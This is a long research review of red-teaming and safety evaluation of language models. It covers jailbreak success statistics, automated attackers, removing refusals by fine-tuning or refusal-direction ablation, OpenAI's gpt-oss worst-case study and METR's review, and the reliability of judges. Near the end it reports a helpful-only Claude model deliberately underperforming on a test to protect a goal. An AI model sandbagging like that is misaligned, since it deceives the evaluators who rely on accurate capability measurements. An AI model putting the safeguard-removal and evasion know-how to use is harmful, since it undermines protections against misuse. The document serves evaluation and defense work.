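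Repeated sampling might help a red-teamer more against a base model than against a tuned one. A base model's failures often depend on how a continuation happens to begin, so another sample may turn out quite differently, whereas a tuned model may refuse the same request nearly every time. This is a guess, since the repeated-sampling experiment described earlier used a tuned Llama 2.

The formula understates the risk when the attacker learns. In the first section's example, skilled elicitation raised the success rate per attempt to 54% on the base model and 24% on the tuned model. An attacker who works out the right approach after some failures would then have a 90% chance of succeeding within three more attempts on the base model and a 56% chance on the tuned model.

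The model's operator can also learn from repeated attempts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed. Operators can also ban accounts. An attacker who runs a base model privately faces neither response and can keep sampling. The same is true of a tuned model whose weights are public, so this advantage depends on how the attacker gets access to the model rather than on whether it is a base model.

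Some testers now count success over a fixed number of attempts. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measured how often models obeyed malicious instructions hidden in material they were processing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attacks were independent, the success rates per attack would be about 0.16% and 17%, a proportionally larger difference than after 15 attempts. But Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so the attacks may not be independent.

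### AI systems as red-teamers

Automated attackers can make extra attempts with little added effort, and they can improve with training, as DeepMind's did against the dialogue-prompted Gopher in 2022. The automated attacks that people outperformed in 2024 were limited to a single message, so that result does not show how people compare with current automated attackers. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its experts had previously needed hours to develop such jailbreaks.

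Developers use automated attackers to improve their safeguards. OpenAI used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 and extend its defences to cover them. For GPT-6 Astra, it retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new ones with its latest internal attackers. In OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

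That is a large improvement against someone who tries once. If attempts are independent, five tries against Sol give an attacker a 93% chance of avoiding a refusal at least once, and the same chance against Astra takes about 30 tries. Thirty tries might discourage a person, but a program can make them easily unless the operator limits or bans it. Avoiding a refusal is only one of the steps in misuse, so these figures are not rates of successful misuse.

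An AI attacker's success also depends on how capable it is relative to its target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 500 pairs of attackers and targets, using language models in place of human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers that scored well on social science questions tended to succeed more often, perhaps because persuading a chatbot draws on some of the same knowledge.

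This seems to conflict with Davies's finding that capability has little to do with resistance. But Davies compared systems whose developers had put very different amounts of work into safeguards, which could easily hide an effect of capability. In addition, his team's attackers were human experts, who may still be at least as good at this task as the targets. If both findings hold, a developer that tests a new model only with an older, weaker attacker may find few failures and mistake the attacker's limits for the model's safety.

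The results on capability gaps concern targets trained to refuse, and they may not carry over to base models. A more capable tuned model might be better at recognising an attacker's purpose and declining. A base model might recognise the purpose equally well, but it has not been trained to resist, and greater knowledge would make its continuation more useful to the attacker. A capability gap in the target's favour could therefore protect a tuned model while making a base model more dangerous. A fair test would also need an attacker that writes documents for the base model to continue. An AI system trained to persuade chatbots could be as inexperienced at this as a human chatbot specialist.

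AI can supply some subject knowledge too. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for a virology task, compared with non-experts using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9, presumably 95%). Hypothetically, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. Every leading model the institute tested also beat human experts at troubleshooting biology and chemistry experiments. An attacker could therefore use one model to check another's answers, which would help most with a base model because so many of its answers are wrong. How much it would help is unknown, since the checking model might refuse or make the same mistakes.

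## Which version of the model to test before release

A developer usually has several versions of a model it could test before release, and they can give very different results on the same questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further, it scored higher than human experts. Which version to test depends on whom the developer is worried about, since someone with a copy of the weights can do things a chatbot user can't, such as train the model further.

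### Five versions and the threats they represent

| Version tested | What the result measures | Whose threat it represents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | Knowledge and skills from pretraining | A thief who takes the weights before tuning, or a downloader of an openly released base model | Skills that tuning adds, and all later safeguards |
| Helpful-only model | What the tuned model can do when it doesn't refuse | A thief or downloader who removes the refusals, or a very skilled jailbreaker | How well the safeguards work, and what further training could add |
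| Tuned model with outside filters off | How well refusal training works alone | A thief or downloader who runs the model unchanged | The protection that filters give, and the effect of removing refusals |
| Released system | What people can get through the product | An ordinary user, or a jailbreaker using the same interface | The capability behind the safeguards |
| Model fine-tuned to be dangerous | Roughly the most that retraining can bring out | A thief or downloader with money and expertise | How few people could do the same, and methods the testers didn't try |

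A low score on a hosted service's released system can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it refused, or that a filter blocked the prompt or the answer. Testing the system again with the external filters off shows how much of the protection comes from refusal training. The UK AI Security Institute has run some of its tests this way.

For an openly released model, the released system is practically the same as the tuned model without filters. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can't filter the inputs or outputs of a model that other people run on their own machines.

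If a model fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible still can't give useful help with a weapon, the released system almost certainly can't either. This assumes the fine-tuning was done well, because testers who trained the model poorly have learned little about what a better-equipped attacker could do. If the fine-tuned model can help, the released system may still be safe, but its safety depends on its safeguards and on keeping the weights secret. Testing only the released system can miss this risk, since a system that never helps may contain a model that would help a great deal once someone has the weights.

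Deciding whether to test the base checkpoint is harder. It lacks most of the safeguards added later, though some base models already refuse requests. It also lacks skills that tuning adds, such as using a browser or working through a long task. If testers ask it questions directly, a low score may show only that they prompted it badly. Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this problem, because testers can check which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability and don't need a usable written reply. A developer could run such a test before tuning begins, for example to see whether filtering the pretraining data had kept dangerous knowledge out of the model.

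Theft of a version without safeguards is also a realistic concern. Bowen and colleagues warn that the risk is especially high for organisations that handle several versions of a model or keep such versions for research.

### What refusals hid in gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 with open weights, so anyone could download and retrain it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could before releasing it. Other developers had estimated the risk of open models by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, but a determined attacker would modify that version.

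The researchers assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They worked on a nearly finished checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters.

They first made the model helpful-only by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it performed about as well as before on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then trained it for specific dangerous uses. For biology, it practised using a web browser and answering specialist questions. Some of these asked it to find errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 hacking puzzles.

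The zero came from Gryphon Free Response, a test that requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20%. The version meant for release scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, but the model exceeded the expert score during the further training. The 0.0 accurately reflected how the version meant for release behaved, but it did not measure the model's knowledge of the subject.

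Refusals substantially affected only this one of OpenAI's four in-house biology tests. The others mostly used harmless questions on related skills, such as finding out why an experiment failed, and the released model answered them. So the choice of version matters most when a test contains openly dangerous questions. A tester can learn a good deal from the released version's answers to harmless questions, but has to assume that skill at those questions carries over to dangerous ones.

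Gpt-oss never refused in the cybersecurity tests, so removing its refusals could not improve its results. Further training seemed to raise its score slightly on professional-level puzzles, but the change was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Many failures had little to do with hacking. The model spent too long on slow commands, misused its tools or stopped too early. It also made little use of the browser, which it didn't try in 74% of cases.

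Repeated attempts would help, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for weaknesses, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool, so testing a helpful-only version that used a browser well would probably have revealed most of the danger in this case. But OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before the experiment, and a less extensively trained model might gain more from specialised training.

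### How OpenAI judged the result

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3. On the four in-house biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher on one and lower on the other three. It never beat o3 on the cybersecurity tests. On four outside biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" risk, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. These results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

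The comparison with other open models also favoured release, since one of them already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI did not fine-tune its competitors' models to make them more dangerous, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become and made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that when each release is judged by what it adds, a series of open models, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

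The study is also a weak test of whether filtering pretraining data makes a model safer. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data. After the same training against refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Halving some datasets therefore made no obvious difference, but removing the dangerous material altogether might.

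The study may not have found the worst case. Its specialist training sets were small, the tools around the model were simple, and the researchers did not try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out. An attacker who improved on these methods might elicit more harmful capabilities from the model.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and other outsiders to review its method before the release. METR published an account of its review in October 2025. It had made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight as implemented. Those eight include five of the urgent ones, and METR considers the remaining urgent one partly addressed.

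Some of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten human experts, so METR thought it especially important for deciding whether a model counted as High risk. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. METR also asked for training data closer to this test, and OpenAI responded by adding the procedures with inserted errors. Even after training on them, gpt-oss scored below the experts' 54%.

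METR also wanted to know which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability. OpenAI responded by publishing separate results for the version trained only to stop refusing. Without those results, a reader could not tell whether the specialist training had taught the model any biology or had just made it more willing to answer.

The main disagreement was about the definition of High risk. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment based on test results, threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share or explain them. OpenAI's case for gpt-oss depends on o3 being below High, which readers can't check. They can only check from the published scores that the fine-tuned model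 is mostly below o3.

The review had other limits. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The threat model also left out some routes to harm. For example, a biology company might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate work and publish the result, giving an attacker a more capable model to start from.

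METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version, though it says its conclusions did not change.

### How the gap grows on Llama 3

OpenAI's experiment required an expensive training operation, but other testers can measure the effect of removing safeguards more cheaply. Dombrowski and colleagues, at FAR.AI, did so for five tuned Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They defined

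effective dangerous capability = accuracy on knowledge questions × rate of compliance with dangerous requests,

and called the difference in this number before and after removing safeguards the "safety gap".

Accuracy was measured on multiple-choice biology questions that are related to weapons but mostly harmless in themselves. It rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing safeguards barely changed it. But removing safeguards raised compliance with openly dangerous biology requests to as much as 95%. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of these requests, although the 70-billion-parameter model complied more often.

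If the smallest and largest models both went from 5% to 95%, the gap would be 0.50 for the smallest (0.55 × 0.90) and 0.77 for the largest (0.85 × 0.90). But each question had four possible answers, so random guessing would get 25% right. After a standard correction for guessing, (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, the smallest model's knowledge score is 0.40 and the largest's is 0.80. The gaps become 0.36 and 0.72, so the largest model's gap is twice the smallest's.

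With safeguards in place, most of the models scored below 0.05 on the combined measure, regardless of size. A developer that tested only the released versions would have seen roughly constant risk as its models grew, even though the larger models were more helpful to someone who removed the safeguards.

The combined measure is only a rough estimate. In the three-step formula from the first section, the last factor is the quality of the answers a model gives when it complies with a harmful request. Dombrowski and colleagues use accuracy on separate, mostly harmless questions instead. They acknowledge that the measure overstates the risk if a model is worse at the dangerous questions than at the harmless ones. They had no dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing a set could be a security risk.

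They removed the safeguards either by fine-tuning, including on a set of 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, or by removing the refusal direction from the model's weights, which their equipment could not do for the largest model. Another model typically rated the fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals', with smaller drops for larger models. Removing the refusal direction left the ratings almost unchanged. Multiple-choice scores did not show the drop from fine-tuning, so a tester who relied on them alone could have damaged a model without noticing and then underestimated what a more careful attacker would get. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) also found in *Behind Harmful Compliance* that ways of removing refusals differ in how much they reduce capability.

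Someone can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, which a developer that considers only malicious retraining would miss. A company might fine-tune an open model on its own harmless data, lose some of the safety training and then offer the result to the public. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore included harmless training sets of 50 and 1,000 examples in their toolkit.

The Llama results are for models with ordinary safety training. Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Qwen-2.5 family, but they did not test models whose developers had tried to make the safeguards resistant to retraining. The gap could be smaller for those models.

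### Publishing both results

Earlier in 2025, Bowen and colleagues proposed that companies report test results both before and after "mitigation", their word for refusal training and filters. The result before mitigation shows what the model could do if misused, and the result after shows how well the safeguards work. They illustrated the idea with four commercial models from 2024. The table repeats the first section's figures for o1 and GPT-4o and adds those for the Claude and Gemini models.

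| Model | Correct answers on hazardous chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Suppose a regulator considers more than 60% accuracy or 20% compliance unacceptable. GPT-4o would have dangerous knowledge and weak safeguards, so it would need stronger safeguards before any release. O1 would have dangerous knowledge but effective safeguards, so OpenAI could offer it as a hosted service but would have to protect the weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro would stay within both limits, and Bowen and colleagues suggest that they might be safe even with open weights.

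If the accuracy limit were 80%, all four would pass on knowledge, and GPT-4o's high compliance would be a warning about later models rather than a reason to withhold it. The outcome therefore depends largely on the limits, which *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of the proposal, describes as arbitrary.

The compliance figures are also imprecise, because there were only 39 requests. A model that complied with 5 of them would have a rate of 13%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 27%. That range includes the 20% limit, so the test can't firmly establish that o1, Claude or Gemini was within it. The suggestion about open weights has even weaker support, because a multiple-choice score from a model that nobody has fine-tuned is weak evidence of what an attacker could train it to do.

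Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge in the released models. This was a reasonable substitute because the models almost never refused the multiple-choice questions. But outsiders still need companies to test the versions without safeguards or provide access to them.

Their survey of company reports found few that gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI published detailed comparisons for o1. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, although its cloud service let customers fine-tune the model without restrictions on the training data. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but did not say how often it refused or report results with safeguards on. Meta described some cybersecurity tests of Llama as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests.

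One objection to testing both ability and refusal is that a company needs only one convincing argument for safety. If a model has no dangerous ability, it hardly matters whether it refuses, and if the released system refuses reliably, its hidden abilities may never reach a user. Bowen and colleagues reply that both results help with planning, because refusal rates on a harmless model show whether the safeguards are ready for a more dangerous one. I don't think this reply makes the refusal test essential for releasing a model already shown to be incapable of serious harm. The case for testing both is much stronger for a capable model that refuses reliably, because someone may steal the weights or find a new jailbreak.

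Another objection is that a version without refusals would be dangerous if stolen. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend strict limits on access. They would also let companies share details privately with government institutes while publishing only whether a model had crossed a given threshold.

### Do helpful-only models show everything?

A helpful-only model is cheaper to make than a model trained for a specific danger, but evaluators disagree about how much testing it reveals. In an online discussion, one evaluator, citing unpublished experience, said these models still give weaker answers on extreme topics and need fine-tuning. Another replied that prompting may be enough to get past the refusals.

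They may be describing different problems. A tester can see a refusal and try another prompt. It is harder to notice when an answer is less detailed than it could be, especially without specialist knowledge, so the tester could conclude that the model lacks the ability.

Published tests confirm that some helpful-only models still refuse. In 2026, researchers examined five of them, including Anthropic's own helpful-only versions of three Claude models. Most complied with nearly all harmful requests, but the helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. When researchers gave Opus 4.5 a goal and told it that doing well at simple arithmetic would get in the way, the helpful-only version deliberately did badly more often than the ordinary one, which could distort a capability test.

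These tests did not measure whether the answers to extreme requests were worse than the model could have given, so they support only part of the first evaluator's claim. The gpt-oss study comes closer because it reports results for both the version trained only to stop refusing and the versions with specialist training. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing, so the study gives little reason to think that testing a helpful-only model would miss much of what it can do. But training the model to browse better was also fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show that prompting alone would have been enough.

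Prompting can sometimes overcome refusals. Some of the other models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss also refused the Gryphon questions, and OpenAI used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers. It did not fine-tune the same models to see whether their answers would have been better.

A direct test would prompt one copy of a helpful-only model, fine-tune another, and give both the same questions. The questions would range from mild to extreme, each paired with a harmless question of similar difficulty. If the prompted copy did worse than the fine-tuned copy only on the extreme questions, leftover safety training would be the likely reason. If it also did worse on the harmless ones, fine-tuning had probably improved the fine-tuned copy's general skill.

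A former OpenAI employee argues for more fine-tuning in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for particular dangerous tasks, and there was limited public evidence that it did so. The gpt-oss study is a clear example of such a test. One commenter pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people later build better tools around the model. That is a reason to repeat the tests after release, particularly for open models, which a company can't take back.

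### What developers tested in 2026

In its 2026 reports, Anthropic describes testing several versions of its models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tracked dangerous capabilities during training by testing multiple helpful-only checkpoints, multiple checkpoints with broad safety training, and the final release candidate. Testing during training can reveal early that a capability is growing, and it reduces the risk of relying on a single checkpoint that happens to perform badly.

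Anthropic also checked whether refusals had affected the results. According to a passage Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, it took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had another Claude model look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and half-hearted help. The sample mixed two partly trained checkpoints, the final model and a helpful-only version. Such a check is most useful with a separate rate for each version. An overall rate could be low because the helpful-only model rarely refused, even if refusals had spoiled many of the final model's results.

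Anthropic reported results for two versions of Claude Opus 5 on a test of running online influence campaigns. The helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run an operation on its own, and the fully trained model refused. Bowen and colleagues asked for this kind of paired result. Readers needed both results to learn that the model lacked the ability and that it had safeguards, which a more capable successor may need.

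In another result, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8, "operating without safeguards", was somewhat better than its predecessor on most of the company's cybersecurity tests. On its own, that phrase could mean that the testers switched off outside filters, removed the model's refusals, or did both. Someone who stole the model could do both, so the difference affects which threat the result covers.

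A released system may now come in more than one version. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released a single model as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A red team that failed to get dangerous help from Fable would learn little about what a Mythos customer could get from the same underlying model.

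As Anthropic describes them, none of these tests used a base checkpoint. That is understandable for a company that offers only tuned models, since its customers can't access the base version and a thief would probably prefer the more capable tuned one. But the results therefore can't show whether the base model was easier or harder to misuse. A developer that plans to publish base weights alongside a tuned model would have to test both, with testers who know how to prompt each.

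## What a red-team result can and cannot show

A red team that gets dangerous help from a model has shown that the model can provide it. If the red team fails, the model may be safe, but the testers may also have tried too few attacks, relied on a poor judge or tested the wrong version. Developers who cite failed attacks as evidence that a model is safe to release are assuming that the testing had none of these problems.

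### From a failed attack to a safe release

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and reports no successes. A developer who concludes from this that the model is safe to release is assuming everything in the left-hand column.

| Assumption | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|
| The team made enough attempts | The model fails rarely, and the team stopped too soon |
| Its attacks resemble those that real attackers will use | The team kept to a few methods or subjects |
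| The judge recognised every success | The judge overlooked some harmful answers |
| The testers brought out what the model can do | Better prompts, tools or training would have brought out more |
| The model failed because it lacked the ability | It refused, and someone may find a way past the refusals |
| The tested version behaves like the released one | The developer changed the model or its filters after the test |

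If each assumption had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be about 53%. The 90% figure is invented, and not every release depends on all six assumptions. For example, mistaking refusal for inability matters less for a hosted service than for an open model like gpt-oss, which scored zero on a biology test because it refused to answer.

Time limits can narrow the range of attacks. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that crowdsourced teams mostly focused on harms that were easy to produce. Harms that take longer to produce may have gone untested.

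Results may not carry over between versions that look alike. In the 2026 study of identically trained models, a new pretraining run alone changed which jailbreaks worked best. Even the same weights can behave differently depending on who hosts them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* document of July 2026, written by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, warns that hosting companies may compress the same model differently or limit how much text it can take in. A tester who uses a degraded copy could underestimate what the model can do elsewhere.

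### What 300 failures can show

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, the bound on the success rate is 1%. If the true rate were higher, the team would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes.

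An attack success rate of 1% can still be dangerous, since an attacker who tries 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper bound on that rate to 1 in 100,000, the red team would need about 300,000 failed attacks without a success, which is practical only with automated attacks.

The bound also covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, no matter how many the team tries. Testing a base model with 300 plain questions doesn't bound the success rate of questions that follow a few worked examples, and 300 attempts with last year's jailbreaks don't bound the success rate of a jailbreak invented next month.

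Repeated attempts may add less than they seem to. Suppose the 300 attempts consisted of 30 requests, each tried 10 times, and the model nearly always treats a given request the same way. The team then has about 30 independent observations, and the bound rises to 10%. A judge that misses successes weakens the result too. If it catches only a share TPR of them, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × TPR),

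so a judge that catches 60% of successes raises the bound for 300 independent attempts from 1% to 1.7%.

When the team sees successes, it should report an interval as well as a rate. Three successes in 300 attempts give a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. For benchmark scores, NIST's report AI 800-3 describes a method that uses generalised linear mixed models, which can account for some questions being harder than others. Researchers tried it on results from 22 language models, and in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Statistical methods like these cannot correct for attacks that the team never tried.

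### Judges that miss refusals and ignore quality

Judges that only search for refusal phrases are especially unsuitable for base models, because they count off-topic text and unusually worded refusals as successes.

Language models used as judges make similar mistakes. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify refusals. On questions about bias, it often missed refusals in which the model explained that the context didn't settle the matter, so the judge needed new instructions. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), a judge built on GPT-4.1-mini made the opposite error, counting replies as refusals even when they went on to give general information about the harmful subject.

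Some replies open with a refusal but then provide the harmful content. This is one reason *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* scores refusal and harm separately.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured how much such judges overstate an attack's success. They collected 1,361 replies to harmful requests, using 17 kinds of jailbreak on four models. Five people rated each reply from harmless to fully harmful. The researchers converted the median rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared it with the scores of several automated judges.

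| Judge | Average score minus human score | Agreement with people on the ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked whether the reply was a refusal | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the reply was | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, with written scoring rules | +0.01 | 0.85 |

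(Agreement is a rank correlation for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.)

Phrase-matching overstated jailbreak success by nearly half the scoring scale. It also tended to rank ineffective jailbreaks above effective ones, so a researcher using it to find the most dangerous attack would often have picked the wrong one.

StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues designed, takes the quality of the reply into account:

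score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

StrongREJECT rates refusal as 0 or 1, and rates how specific and convincing a reply is from 0 to 1. A vague reply that doesn't refuse, rated 0.2 for being specific and 0.4 for being convincing, would score their average, 0.3. A judge that only checks for refusals would give the same reply a score of 1. HarmBench's classifier answers only yes or no but did almost as well as StrongREJECT. A yes/no judge can therefore be right on average if it checks for harmful content, although it can't distinguish a barely useful answer from an excellent one.

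StrongREJECT may give a high score to an answer that is convincing but wrong. The comparison included no base models. Three of the four models had safety training, and the fourth, Dolphin, was close to a helpful-only model because its developers had trained away its safety tuning. Testers would need to check even the better judges against human ratings before using them on a base model's text.

The choice of requests affects a result as much as the choice of judge. In AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, 24 ask for instructions to make a bomb, so a model's handling of that one subject is counted 24 times. Another set includes a question about marijuana that GPT-4 readily answers without any jailbreak. Questions like this make an attack look more effective than it is, while unanswerable ones can make a model look safer. Souly and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published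 result that reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but the replies they got were mostly empty or incoherent.

Results from tests of excessive refusal also depend on the prompts used. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that several models refused harmless requests far more often on XSTest than on another benchmark, so a model can look overcautious on one and well balanced on the other. XSTest includes questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

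### Attacks that make the answers worse

Judges that look only for refusals overstate jailbreaks' success, partly because some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested this by applying 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to Dolphin, a model that complies without a jailbreak, so any change in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's accuracy on 171 harmless exam questions.

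Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more directly. Judging a harmful answer takes expertise, so they made models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions on biology or mathematics, used eight kinds of attack to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were right. They defined

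jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of the answers obtained by the attack) / original accuracy.

The tax counts only attempts that produced an answer, so it measures the loss of quality separately from the chance of a refusal. In the three-step formula from the first section, it is the proportional fall in the last factor. For the hypothetical tuned model in that section, this factor fell from 0.80 to 0.60 under skilled elicitation, a tax of 25%.

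The tax from real attacks ranged from almost zero to a 92% relative drop in accuracy. If a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly, a 92% tax leaves it with about 7%. The highest taxes came from attacks that use a second language model to rewrite the request. Fine-tuning the refusals away, or filling the prompt with examples of compliance, largely preserved accuracy. An attack's success rate did not clearly indicate its tax, so two attacks with equal success rates could differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

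Claude 3.5 Haiku lost less accuracy when attacked. The researchers reworded school maths problems to involve subjects such as weapons, which triggered the model's own safety training. Under attack, its accuracy on these problems was up to 26% lower than on similar problems about harmless subjects such as unicorns.

In the Llama experiments, jailbreaks reduced performance at least as much in larger models as in smaller ones. More recent results from Anthropic suggest that more capable models lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of mostly biological multiple-choice questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

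The two studies used different attacks, which may explain much of the disagreement. Most of Anthropic's 28 jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, and a stronger model is better at decoding it. None needs a second model to rewrite the request, the approach that reduced performance most in the earlier experiments. Anthropic's result therefore shows that a capable model can lose very little performance when jailbroken, but not that this is now true of every jailbreak.

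Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated technique, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. It also got past Anthropic's filters on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model. With only 25 requests, even a 100% success rate is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%. An exchange counts as a success if the filter fails to block it, so the successes may include replies in which the model itself refused.

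Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe should not count on jailbreaks degrading its answers. This is good advice for the kind of questions they tested, but long tasks may be different because small errors can build up over many steps. In a preliminary experiment with a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance on a long task by 40% on average.

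If the hypothetical tuned model in the first section had a tax of 7.7% instead of 25%, its success rate under skilled elicitation would rise from 24% to 29%. Refusals would then provide most of its remaining protection.

### When a reported success overstates the danger

False positives can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, especially when real successes are rare. Suppose 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures. The observed success rate would be about 2.1%, roughly 20 times the true rate, and only about 1 in 23 of the flagged answers would be a real success. Having a specialist reread the flagged answers would correct most of this with modest effort.

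A fluent answer can also fool a judge who doesn't know the subject. Many of the wrong maths answers that Nikolić and colleagues obtained would have looked like successful jailbreaks to a judge without an answer key, and harmful requests seldom come with one. Judges may often make this error with base models once a good prompt makes them sound like experts, because a confident tone is easier to imitate than correct instructions.

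Readers can also mistake a helpful-only result for the risk of the released product. Suppose a helpful-only model gives a useful answer to 60% of dangerous requests, and the released system's safeguards stop 99% of attempts without affecting the quality of the rest. A user of the product would then succeed on 0.6% of attempts. The 60% figure still applies to someone who steals the weights and removes the refusals, so a report needs to state whether it describes the risk from the product or from stolen weights.

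### Does harmful text mean real help?

Even an accurate answer may add little to what an attacker could do without the model. Souly and colleagues chose questions that someone with internet access could answer within an hour, so that judges could check the replies and publishing them would do no harm. A perfect score on these questions shows that the model complied, but not that it enabled anyone to do something they couldn't do before.

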